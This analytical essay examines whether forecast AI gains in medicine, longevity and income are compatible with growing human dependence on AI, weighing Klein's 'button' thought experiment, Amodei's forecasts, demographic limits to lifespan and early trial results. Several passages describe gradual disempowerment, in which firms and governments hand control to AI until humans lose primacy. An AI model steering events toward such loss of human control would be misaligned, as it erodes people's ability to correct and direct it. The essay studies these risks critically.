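# Whether AI-driven gains in health, lifespan and wealth are compatible with growing human dependence on AI

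## The question and its terms

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence often predict both that AI will cure diseases, lengthen lives and raise incomes, and that people will come to rely on it for nearly everything, perhaps including the running of their own societies. Writers disagree about whether these outcomes are compatible, partly because "compatible" covers several questions. The worry that they are not appears in fiction and economics from the early twentieth century, and it has become a practical matter as AI systems have begun to match specialists at parts of their work.

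### Klein's button

Ezra Klein's New York Times column "Would You Press This Button?" (October 18, 2026; published in Bulgarian as *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*) combines these gains with dependence in a hypothetical trade. Klein asks Americans to imagine a button that would make China the world's first hyperpower. China would race ahead of the United States in technology, manufacturing capacity and wealth creation. Its workforce of people and robots would grow so large that Americans could barely make out what was happening at the front of economics, science or even geopolitics. In return, the world economy would boom and Americans would become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and superb entertainment. Machines would do their work, mood-lifting drugs would look after their minds, and they might not need jobs to live long and in luxury.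 But they could never regain the control they had given up.

The example of China makes the loss of control easy to feel. An American who hesitates to press the button, though it seems to hurt nobody and makes everyone richer, may already think that running one's own affairs has value apart from income. Or they may hesitate because they doubt that a supreme China would go on sharing. Klein's terms don't remove that doubt, because they make the loss of control permanent without guaranteeing that the medicines and the money will keep coming.

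Klein then puts AI in China's place. Silicon Valley uses p(doom) as shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Klein instead considers what he calls p(utopia), the future that AI's inventors and investors hope for, and finds it a more extreme version of the world behind the button. He cites Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old whistleblower who had filed complaints at the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon went on The Daily Show to warn that AI could wipe people out, but he also told its host, Jon Stewart, that he believed in the utopia, a future with no jobs, high incomes for all, and the profits of fully automated production shared among human beings.

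Klein illustrates the receding frontier with mathematics. OpenAI had just published more than 700 manuscripts with solutions to nearly 400 problems. Two of those problems were central to the field of Klein's father, a retired mathematician who had studied how electrons move through disordered crystals. His father had thought that nobody had any idea how to solve them, but OpenAI's systems solved them in an afternoon. Klein imagines a future in which AI systems use such results to pose harder problems and other systems solve those, until after some years no person can follow the mathematics, though everyone benefits from the new materials and energy sources it produces.

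The analogy is imperfect in one important way, because the button is a single decision that one public makes knowing the terms, and nobody is offering the public such a decision about AI. Klein expects what he calls "gradual disempowerment", a long series of small handovers, each of them sensible to whoever makes it. He expects companies to give AI work, and later management decisions, because it gives them an edge. Governments would let it make battlefield decisions because it is faster, and AI laboratories would let one system build the next. Anyone who held back would lose ground to competitors who didn't. Klein sees the same process in personal life with Muse, an assistant from Meta that had spent weeks at the top of Apple's app charts. By his account, the underlying model is fairly simple, and Muse is useful because people give it access to their email, calendars and bank accounts. Someone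 who does that to save an hour a week is not considering the future of human self-government. If Klein is right about this process, people could end up with the button's outcome without ever having had the chance to refuse it.

The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg reports that Klein's column ends without a clear answer on whether he would press the button himself. Mark Fondacaro (2026), in *Would I Press the AI Button?*, reads the column as "a troubled maybe-not" and quotes Klein's complaint that AI "promises inferiority as a condition of prosperity."

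Fondacaro, who works in law and psychology, thinks Klein is looking from the top of the intellectual hierarchy, and that most people already live among things they don't understand. Fondacaro does not know how his medicines were made or what keeps the electrical grid running, and many of his students grew up in places where people they would never meet made the important decisions. Klein anticipates this objection and replies that the frontier has until now remained "a fundamentally human story" because some human always stood at it. Fondacaro answers that society has controlled MRI machines through regulation, licensing, liability and professional norms, not by understanding their physics. He thinks the same kinds of institution will decide how much say people keep over AI. He also doubts that a machine at the frontier must leave people behind. He cites Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), who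 examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players of the board game Go over 71 years and found that human decisions improved after AI programs surpassed the best players.

He is right about who has control today. But the institutions on his list work because someone in them can check a claim or hire someone who can. If no such person exists, a licensing board has to rely on one AI system's output to test another's, and it is an open question whether that still counts as human control. The Go result is encouraging about human learning, but those players improved by studying programs that still beat them, and Klein's complaint was about who is ahead.

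### Three meanings of "compatible"

In the button case, the riches and the loss of control arrive together, but people dispute whether that is true of the real case. Calling AI's gains compatible with dependence on AI may mean only that a society can have both at once, or that it can keep both, or that a life with both is a good one. The answer can differ for each meaning, as ordinary cases show.

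Some goods are incompatible with some kinds of dependence. A student who wants to be able to do arithmetic in her head won't learn to if she uses a calculator for every sum. Health, long life and income seem different. A cure works on the patient whoever discovered it. People with type 1 diabetes depend completely on manufactured insulin, and many of them live long and good lives, so dependence alone does not rule out such gains.

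Some combinations of wealth and dependence exist for a while and then end. In the 1970s the Pacific island of Nauru had one of the highest incomes per head in the world, nearly all of it from phosphate mining. The phosphate ran down, the state's investments went badly, and the income collapsed. An islander who died in 1985 would have seen the arrangement as a success, so a claim that such a combination can last needs to include a length of time.

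The combination of these gains with dependence on AI can last without being good. Suppose an heir's trustees pay for everything he could want until he dies, but also decide where he lives, whom he sees and what he does all day. He is rich, healthy and secure for life. Many people would turn down his position. Those who would take it disagree with them about what makes a life go well, and more evidence about the trust fund would not settle that disagreement.

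Arguments about AI often shift between these meanings. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, which an OpenAI employee adapted from a lecture at Harvard, starts with a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the factories better than any human competitor, even one with AI help. Human managers only slow such a company down, so they and the owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI. If this happens across the world economy, people lose their leading place in commerce. The lecturer considers very different outcomes after that. Machines that held humans in high regard might let them benefit from enormous wealth, or people might matter less and less until they could no longer shape events, perhaps with a few of them keeping extraordinary power. Human primacy ends in every version, but the versions differ in whether the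 prosperity lasts, and for whom.

The American writers Kelsey Piper and Hanania disagree about the good life, and their disagreement does not depend on the growth figures. Piper, a journalist, supposes in her essay "What happens if we build it and nobody dies?" that AI goes well by the usual measures. She worries that output could rise a hundredfold or even a thousandfold and still leave most people with little to look forward to, and she thinks people could do much better than that with AI so powerful. Hanania found the essay annoying, and the title of his reply, *Humans Were Never in Control*, suggests why.

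The three questions also call for different evidence. Research in medicine and economics can provide considerable evidence on whether AI's gains and human dependence occur together, because early cases already exist. Nobody has observed a civilization depend for a century on machines more capable than itself, so claims about whether the two can last together rest on reasoning about incentives and on partial precedents like Nauru. Whether such a life would be good is an ethical question, though facts about how people fare without work or responsibility are relevant. Someone can consistently answer yes to the first two questions and still choose not to press the button.

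### Four terms

**Powerful AI** here means AI that outperforms the best human experts in most fields and can carry out long tasks on its own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bases his forecasts on roughly this kind of system. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further and expects AI "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. Klein describes a test that gives some idea of how close current systems are. Theoretical physicists set AI systems 50 unpublished problems, each about a day's work for a specialist, and the best system solved 98% of them for less than $3 apiece. The physicists had first given it a lower score because of their own mistakes. The test shows expert performance in only one field, on problems with definite answers, and a day's work is still short compared with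 the long tasks in the definition.

**Dependence** on AI means being unable to keep some good without it, except through severe sacrifice. A Muse user who could go back to answering her own email relies on the assistant but does not depend on it. Patel describes dependence in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, while discussing the US Department of War's decision to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk. He argues that defense contractors can still cut out Anthropic's models today, but that AI will eventually be part of how companies build, maintain and operate every product. He suspects that most technology firms, if they had to choose then, would give up Pentagon contracts rather than AI.

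**Control** is the practical ability of people to direct, correct or end what AI systems do on their behalf. A legal right to switch a system off does not count if using it would do too much harm. The definition leaves out understanding, which Klein considers inseparable from control, because Fondacaro's MRI example shows that at least the ordinary citizen can have one without the other. People can also depend on something that remains under human control. Diabetics cannot do without insulin, yet regulators and courts firmly control the companies that make it.

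**Disempowerment** means that people in general lose influence over where their society goes. It is relative if they stay well off or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, and absolute if they can no longer secure even their basic needs.

### Forster's machine and Keynes's grandchildren

E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", published in 1909, is the classic story of comfortable dependence. Humanity lives underground, one person to a room, and a worldwide Machine delivers food, music, medicine and conversation at the press of a button. A woman named Vashti lectures on music to listeners she never meets. Her son Kuno, who has climbed to the surface without permission, tries to tell her that people have lost something, and she finds him embarrassing. People are physically dependent too, because the authorities kill infants who seem likely to grow up strong and so be unhappy in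 such rooms. Nobody understands the whole Machine, since each technician knows only his own part. The first faults are small, such as gasps in the music, smelly bathwater and beds that fail to appear. People complain and then get used to them, until they learn that the apparatus that repairs the Machine also needs repair. When the Machine finally stops, the people underground die, and only the exiles on the surface are left. Forster accepts that comfort and dependence can coexist for generations, but not forever, and he uses Kuno to argue that such a life isn't worth having even while the Machine still works.

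In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), written as the Depression set in, the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, provided that they avoided major wars and large increases in population. People would then have solved the economic problem, as he called the struggle for subsistence, and three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week would satisfy their remaining need to work. Keynes feared that this leisure would cause something like a general nervous breakdown among people whose habits and instincts had formed around earning a living, and he thought that learning to live well without that pressure would be humanity's permanent problem. He raised the question of the good life without considering dependence, since nobody in his essay gives up control of anything. Incomes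 in Britain and the United States have risen by roughly the multiple he predicted, but a full-time job in either country still takes more than twice his 15 hours a week. Klein, who is skeptical of a future without jobs, offers a reason that would also explain why Keynes was wrong about hours. He writes that people are very good at finding things to do, and that nobody in the agricultural past could have imagined that making podcasts would become a full-time profession.

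## The gains that are forecast and the evidence for them

The most detailed account of what people might gain is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Amodei, the head of a company that sells AI. He supposes that powerful AI arrives soon and that everything goes right, and considers what would happen in the five to ten years after that. He admits that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they list the benefits of their products, but he gives reasons for his numbers, so readers can test them.

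### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei imagines a powerful AI that runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects it to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Doctors could then prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95 percent or more, and cure most genetic disease. They could also cure most mental illness and prevent Alzheimer's, and people might live to 150.

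He gets there by asking how much more intelligence would help, much as an economist might ask what one more worker would add to a farm. He thinks it would help biology a great deal. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks these discoveries are limited by a shortage of talented researchers. The same few people make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects often started small and unpromising. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many AI researchers could pursue them in parallel. He therefore guesses that powerful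 AI would increase the rate of discovery at least tenfold.

This argument relies on hindsight. CRISPR looks overdue now that its use is known, but nobody keeps a list of the equally clever ideas that failed after ten years in the laboratory. Scientists who make several big discoveries also tend to have better equipment and more money than their colleagues, so their record doesn't isolate the effect of talent. Amodei's best example of AI succeeding in biology is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. It learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades working out, and he grants that biologists usually lack data of that quality. The tenfold figure could still be right, but someone who accepted all his facts could reasonably estimate threefold instead.

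Amodei does not expect a hundredfold speed-up, because more intelligence can't shorten some delays. Cells grow at their own pace, animal experiments take months, and long-term studies of people can take decades. Some experiments can't start until others have finished. He worries less about clinical trials, which he argues take years largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect a benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. If AI produced drugs with effects as clear as those of the vaccines, each drug took about a year, and many were tested at once, the work would fit within the decade he forecasts, even with a few attempts at each problem.

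He is less confident about money than about medicine. Income per head is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and AI can't overcome corruption or weak institutions through invention alone. In his "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20 percent a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years. At 20 percent a year, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure comes close to China's level of roughly $13,000, and population growth would lower it. He cites as precedent several East Asian economies that sustained growth of about 10 percent late in the twentieth century, but no large economy has sustained 20 percent for a decade.

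Amodei doubts that governments will, or should, turn their economic policy over to an AI. Yet he attributes half of the 20 percent growth to AI-enabled decisions and speaks of "AI finance ministers and central bankers." A country that wanted all of this growth might have to accept a good deal of dependence on AI.

### Why 150 is not on trend

Life expectancy is the average number of years a newborn would live if today's death rates at each age stayed fixed. Amodei calls a lifespan of 150 "on trend" because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, and a compressed twenty-first century would double it again. This projection depends on assuming that life expectancy doubles, since adding another 35 years would bring it only to 110. Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That’s Good* (2026) uses a linear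 trend instead. Global life expectancy rose by about a quarter of a year per year during the twentieth century. At that pace, it would reach 91 by 2100 and pass 150 in the middle of the twenty-fourth century.

Much of the increase also came from preventing deaths in childhood, and rich countries have few of those left to prevent. A two-year-old who is saved from measles and lives to 75 gains 73 years, while a woman of 75 who survives a heart attack may gain eight. American life expectancy at birth rose from 49.2 years in 1900 to 77.9 in 2007, but *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* describes the gains from age 65 onward as "quite slow and probably getting slower."

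Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* puts the world average at 32 years in 1900 and 73 in 2023, and says that falling child mortality explains only part of the rise. In high-income countries, a 65-year-old's chance of reaching 80 rose from 48 percent in 1973 to 75 percent in 2023, according to *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*. But 86 percent of people in those countries now survive to 65, so most of the deaths left to prevent are in old age.

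Deaths in old age follow a regular pattern. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that adult death rates climb exponentially with age, and in modern populations they double about every eight years. A 78-year-old is roughly twice as likely to die within a year as a 70-year-old. If $m(x)$ is the death rate at age $x$, then

$m(x) = m_0 \cdot 2^{x/8}$

Each halving of the death rate at every age gives everyone the death rate of a person eight years younger, since $m(x)/2 = m(x-8)$, and adds about eight years to life expectancy. Going from 80 to 150 therefore takes 70/8, or 8.75, halvings. Medicine would have to cut the death rate at every adult age by a factor of $2^{8.75}$, or about 430. (From Amodei's starting point of 75, the cut is more than 600-fold.) An 80-year-old, who today has about a 5 percent chance of dying within the year, would have to be about as safe as a ten-year-old.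 Amodei says that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that pace, a 430-fold cut would take 300 years. To achieve it in ten, death rates would have to fall by 45 percent every year.

Slowing aging itself would be far more effective. Suppose a treatment left a 30-year-old's risk of death unchanged but made it double every 16 years instead of every eight. By the same formula, ignoring deaths before 30, life expectancy would rise from 80 to about 115. To reach 150, the doubling time would have to be about 26 years, which means people would age at less than a third of the present speed. Medicine did nothing comparable in the last century. Clean water, vaccines and antibiotics stopped people from dying early but did not make them age more slowly.

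Amodei acknowledges that the biology is different, but argues that any smooth trend in something complex is the sum of very different components, and that human science would probably have found some way to continue this one. He also points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and to turtles that live for 200 years. The rat result is more useful evidence, but even if the best drug worked as well in people, it would extend an 80-year life only to 120. The turtles show that long-lived animals can evolve, but not whether anyone can make an adult human live much longer.

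A better reply to the arithmetic is that nobody needs the whole 430-fold cut at once. A 50-year-old won't need treatments for 120-year-olds for another 70 years. The gerontologist de Grey (2004) named this idea in *Escape Velocity*. A person's risk of dying rises by about 10 percent with each year of age in the range where most people die. If medicine cut the risk at every age by more than that each year, people's remaining life expectancy would grow as they aged. Amodei uses the same term and thinks that a lifespan of 150 might give most people now alive enough time to reach that point, though he says there's no guarantee that biology allows it. But the required pace is five times the decline he reports for cancer, and medicine would have to sustain it for decades across all the main causes of death.

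Amodei concedes in a footnote that people might double the human lifespan within his decade without yet knowing that they had done so. Vaccine trials can be quick because infections show up within months, but a drug's effect on lifespan takes much longer to observe. If a drug halved the speed of aging in a large group of 70-year-olds, their death rate after eight years would be about 1.4 times what it was at the start, compared with twice in an untreated group. A big trial could detect that difference, but it would take most of the decade and could not show that the effect would last to age 150. Amodei therefore puts his hopes in biomarkers of aging, measurements in blood or tissue that researchers could use to find out quickly whether a drug works. He adds that these must stay reliable once developers start designing drugs to improve them. A drug might improve the blood test result without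 slowing the patient's aging, and researchers would have to follow people for years to rule that out.

### Olshansky's limit

The demographer S. Jay Olshansky has argued for more than three decades that the rise in life expectancy must slow. In *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, he describes how he and his colleagues calculated early on that curing cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy, that curing heart disease would add about four and a half, and that curing all fatal diseases together would bring it to about 90. The gains are limited because a man cured of cancer at 80 still has an 80-year-old's heart, kidneys and brain, and something else soon kills him. Even if every cure on Amodei's list arrives, lifespan could therefore still fall 60 years short of his forecast.

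Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues tested the prediction in "Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century," published in Nature Aging in 2024. They used death records since 1990 from the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries with the longest life expectancy. The news article *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* gives their main results. Gains had slowed markedly, and in the United States they had almost stopped even before the pandemic. On average, 5.1 percent of girls and 1.8 percent of boys born now in these places would reach 100. The figures were highest in Hong Kong, at 12.8 and 4.4 percent. Death rates would have to fall by 20.3 percent to raise women's life expectancy from 88 to 89, and by 9.5 percent to raise men's from 82 to 83. The eight-year rule gives 8.3 percent for one extra year, so it may understate the difficulty, at least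 for women.

Some researchers dispute the slowdown. In *Human life expectancies are still rising*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Vinicius and Migliano object that the earlier optimists claimed steady progress in the world record for life expectancy, which passes from one country to another, and not within each country. Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy* traces this record for women back to 1840, from Norway to the non-Maori population of New Zealand and onward, and notes that it has repeatedly broken predicted limits. With two more decades of data, Vinicius and Migliano find that the record is still climbing in a straight line.

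Regional data partly support both sides. In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) divided 13 Western European countries into 450 regions. In the regions with the shortest lives, men's annual gain in life expectancy fell from 129 days in the 1990s to 59 in the 2010s. In the longest-lived tenth of regions, it fell only from 90 days to 77. The researchers call progress in these regions remarkably stable and conclude that people can go on extending their lives. But women's annual gain there fell by about a quarter, from 60 days to 44.

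Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, followed people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. This avoids the jumps that epidemics and wars cause in ordinary life expectancy, which combines the death rates of a single year. Between the generations born in 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years for each later year of birth. For people born from 1939 to 2000, six forecasting methods put the rise at between 0.22 and 0.29 years. More than half of the slowdown came from death rates among children under five, which are now so low that they can fall little further. None of the generations studied is forecast to live to 100 on average. When the researchers assumed that death rates would fall twice as fast as forecast, they still found a substantial slowdown.

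The demographers disagree over a few months of life expectancy per birth year, and neither position gives Amodei's forecast much support. Even if life expectancy had kept rising by 0.46 years per birth year, which Andrade and colleagues reject, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average, and the average would reach 150 only for those born around 2090.

Other critics accept the slowdown but deny that it bears on new medicine. De Grey granted that the Nature Aging paper gives solid evidence that lifespans won't rise by much more than a decade without a breakthrough against aging, but complained that its title calls such a breakthrough implausible without any evidence. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* argues similarly for the advocates that medicine's record is a poor guide to what treating aging would do, because until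 recently medicine treated the diseases of old age and left aging alone. No treatment for aging has yet reached patients widely. Olshansky and his colleagues themselves wrote that their limits "are not brick walls for longevity," and Olshansky considers aging modifiable and wants more research on it.

De Grey is right about the title, because death records from 1990 to 2019 can't show the effect of drugs that nobody had. But his objection also means that the forecast of 150 depends entirely on those drugs. In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that the first person to live to 150 had already been born. Austad says they agreed from the start that he could win only if scientists made a breakthrough against aging, probably by the middle of this century. Amodei is in effect predicting that AI will deliver that breakthrough, and much sooner.

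Longer lives may also bring more years of illness. Healthspan, the number of years a person lives in good health, has not kept up with lifespan. *Global Healthspan-Lifespan Gaps Among 183 World Health Organization Member States* reports that global life expectancy rose by 6.5 years over two decades, while health-adjusted life expectancy rose by 5.4. Olshansky expects the gap to widen if doctors keep curing one disease at a time, because the survivors will be older and frailer. Treatments that slowed aging would avoid this and could be well worth having even if nobody lived to 150.

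### What trials have measured

The benefits researchers have measured so far are much smaller than anything on Amodei's list. The largest of the trials, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard Swedish breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a program determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and it helped them spot suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

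The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors find after a clear screening result and before the next round is over. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Chance could explain that difference, since the data are consistent with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 percent more. The researchers had aimed to show that AI led to at most 20 percent more, and they narrowly did. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and produced no more false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that, in earlier results from the trial, AI screening detected 29 percent more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

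There is no serious doubt that labor was saved. Patients probably benefited too, but it is harder to estimate by how much because the trial counted cancers rather than deaths. Some of the additional tumors might never have harmed anyone, and finding those would raise the detection rate without saving lives.

The best-known result in AI drug development is for rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients in China received one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. At the end, patients on the highest daily dose could blow out an average of 98 milliliters more air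 after a deep breath than at the start, while those on placebo could blow out 20 milliliters less. This is encouraging because patients with the disease normally only get worse. But each group had fewer than 20 people, the trial mainly tested safety, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems. A larger and longer trial is needed to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

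Penda Health, which runs low-cost primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, worked with OpenAI to build AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during the visit and flags possible problems. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When the clinics later asked patients whether they felt better, any difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. Most primary care patients recover anyway, so the study would have needed far more of them to detect a health benefit. Because OpenAI helped run the study, independent researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on the exact percentages.

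The World Bank's trial in Nigeria concerned education, which Amodei mentions only in passing but which affects later incomes. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) describes a six-week after-school program in which secondary school pupils practiced English with a chatbot while teachers guided them. Pupils randomly selected for the program scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than the others, and 0.31 higher on a test that also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI. Few education programs in poor countries do so well in so short a time. However, the comparison group got no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of extra hours with a teacher.

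### Wages and hours

AI can raise output without raising pay or shortening the working week, and the evidence so far is strongest for higher output. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour with the assistant's suggestions. The newest and least skilled agents gained the most, while the best gained little.

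Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, including software development, teaching and accounting, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Chatbot users said they saved about 3 percent of their working time, but their pay and recorded hours did not change. The data were precise enough to rule out all but very small average effects on either.

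American evidence on leisure is less encouraging. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used time diaries and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less free time, the opposite of the short working week that Keynes expected. They suggest that AI makes an hour of work more valuable and lets employers monitor it more closely, and that competition passes much of the benefit on to customers. The diaries don't record whether a person used AI, so something else about these occupations might explain part of the pattern.

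These findings describe people who use AI as a tool. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots could do much less than the systems that solved the physics problems Klein describes. The forecast of a life without work assumes that AI replaces workers altogether, and a 3 percent time saving among Danish accountants is weak evidence for or against that. Amodei finds the economic question harder than the medical one. He expects people to keep an advantage in some tasks for a while, but in the long run he thinks AI will be so cheap and capable that the present economic system will no longer make sense. He says a universal basic income is probably only a small part of the answer and that nobody has yet described the rest well. The high incomes he forecasts therefore depend on arrangements for sharing the gains that do not exist yet.

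### Sorting the gains

The demonstrated gains are modest. AI lets radiologists find more breast cancers with much less work, reduces errors in clinicians' records, and raises output in some jobs. It has probably helped pupils learn. Nobody has yet shown in a trial that AI lengthens lives, and the best national data show no rise in pay from its use.

Much of Amodei's medical list is plausible. Cures for many cancers and infections would continue work that is already succeeding, and AI could bring them forward by decades without reaching his tenfold speed-up. Olshansky calculates that they would raise life expectancy to about 90 at most. Poor countries could gain more years than that without any new biology. In 2023 life expectancy was 83.7 years for women and 78.5 for men in high-income countries, but 66.1 and 62.2 in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality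 and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries*. Closing that gap would add 16 to 18 years to life expectancy in sub-Saharan Africa. Amodei hopes that about half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within the decade his forecast covers. The eradication of smallpox and near-eradication of polio are precedents for delivery on that scale. Higher output across whole economies is also plausible, though no one knows how much of it would reach workers.

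A lifespan of 150 is speculative, because it requires a treatment for aging that nobody has shown to work in people, and confirming that people live that long would take far longer than the decade in which Amodei expects the gain. Growth of 20 percent a year in poor countries is also speculative, as is a world in which machines do the work and everyone has a high income.

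## What it means to depend on AI for a gain

If AI delivers much of what Amodei forecasts, including cures for most cancers and incomes several times as high as today's, people might be able to keep those gains without AI, or they might lose them soon after it stopped. We can use a withdrawal test to tell these cases apart. The test is to work out what people would lose if the AI behind a gain shut down for good tomorrow, how fast they would lose it, and what they could use instead. They depend on the AI if they couldn't keep the gain without severe hardship.

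The result can depend on how long the shutdown lasts and how much warning people get. Many hospitals could manage on paper for an afternoon but not for a year, and a year's warning would let them prepare. The result also depends less on how people managed before AI than on what they could do without it tomorrow. Customers managed without online banking in 1990 because their town had a bank branch. If the bank has since sold the building, a failure of online banking would leave them worse off than they were in 1990.

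### Reliance, compulsion and lock-in

In the Swedish breast cancer trial, AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. If the software stopped working, the clinics could go back to having two radiologists read every mammogram. They would probably miss a few more cancers and their radiologists would be busier, but screening would continue. Such use of AI is reliance, meaning that people could still do the task another way with tolerable drawbacks.

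Now suppose the health service responds to the saving by training fewer radiologists, until those who remain can only just keep up. The old method would give each of them nearly 80 percent more reading, because work that had fallen to 56 percent of its former level would return to 100. Women would wait much longer for results, or clinics would have to give up the second reading. New radiologists take about a decade to train. The clinics would now depend on the software, though nobody had changed a line of it. (This assumes that the remaining radiologists could still read mammograms well unaided, which is a separate matter of skill loss.)

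People also call someone dependent on a thing he can't stop using. A man might ask a chatbot forty times a day whether his girlfriend's messages sound annoyed. If the chatbot shut down, he might be miserable for a week and then feel better, but he would have lost nothing he needed. Someone with type 1 diabetes doesn't crave insulin but would die without it. Psychiatrists disagree about whether compulsive chatbot use deserves a diagnosis, and neither of the main diagnostic manuals lists it. Either way, a questionnaire about compulsion doesn't measure whether people could keep their health or income without AI.

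Dependence on a single supplier is another kind of dependence. A law firm might have built its document searches around one company's model, so that moving to another would take a year. If the price doubled, the firm would probably pay it, but it could eventually switch. The defense contractors in Patel's example have nearly the opposite problem. They could change suppliers, but he expects that they will eventually be unable to give up AI. More competition among AI companies would help the law firm, but it would not help the contractors if a flaw common to all the models forced every AI company to shut down at once.

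### People, institutions and societies

Casey Harrell, an American with the nerve disease ALS, could no longer speak clearly when surgeons at the University of California, Davis, put electrodes in his brain in 2023. Software decodes his attempts to speak, and a computer reads the words aloud. Without the software, he would have to go back to much slower ways of communicating. Harrell depends on AI, but a failure of his software would not disrupt the country he lives in.

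An institution can depend on AI even when the people it serves don't. A card company may use AI to check every payment for fraud in a fraction of a second, which no human staff could do. If the AI failed, the company might have to refuse most payments or accept ruinous losses, but its customers could still pay with another company's card or with cash.

A society can also depend on AI even if each of its institutions seems to have an alternative. If the software failed at one Swedish clinic, that clinic could borrow radiologists from its neighbors, but there would be none to spare if it failed at every clinic on the same day. A survey of clinic directors would miss this problem, because each could truthfully say that their clinic had a backup.

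*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes how a society could reach this state through the kind of small, sensible handovers that Klein expects, a process the paper calls enfeeblement. Each handover makes it slightly harder to manage without AI. Eventually, Grey and Segerie argue, society may have dismantled so much of what it needs to function without AI that it practically can't go back.

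The early steps are convincing, and the radiologists show how they might happen. The claim about a point of no return is weaker, because Grey and Segerie offer no example of one, and people have recovered lost abilities before. The US government stopped making Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, and the staff who knew the process retired or moved on. When the government needed more, it spent years and tens of millions of dollars relearning how to make it. But Fogbank was a single material, and the engineers could still draw on the rest of modern industry. A society that had to relearn hundreds of things at once would find it much harder.

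### Gains that outlast the AI

A lasting gain remains after the AI that produced it stops, while a maintained gain ends or shrinks. People can therefore have any number of lasting gains without depending on AI. They don't necessarily depend on AI for a maintained gain either, because they may have a good substitute or may hardly miss the gain. Few people would suffer without AI film recommendations, for example.

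The eradication of smallpox, achieved without AI, is the clearest example of a lasting gain. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and countries then stopped vaccinating. If an AI had planned the whole campaign and shut down in 1980, nobody would have caught smallpox because of the shutdown. Even this gain needs some protection, because most people born since the 1970s have no immunity. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still keep the virus, and in 2018 Canadian scientists reported building horsepox, a close relative, from mail-order DNA. If governments came to use AI to check DNA orders for dangerous sequences, the world's freedom from smallpox would depend slightly on AI.

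A vaccine that AI designs and people manufacture would usually be a lasting gain too. Once a factory has the recipe, it can keep making the vaccine with the AI switched off. People still have to make and inject it for the babies born each year, but factory staff and nurses can do that. The gain is less secure if the germ changes quickly. Most measles vaccines still come from a virus that doctors took from an American schoolboy in 1954, but flu viruses change so quickly that manufacturers update their vaccines every year. If people couldn't design those updates without AI, protection against flu would fade within a few seasons of a shutdown.

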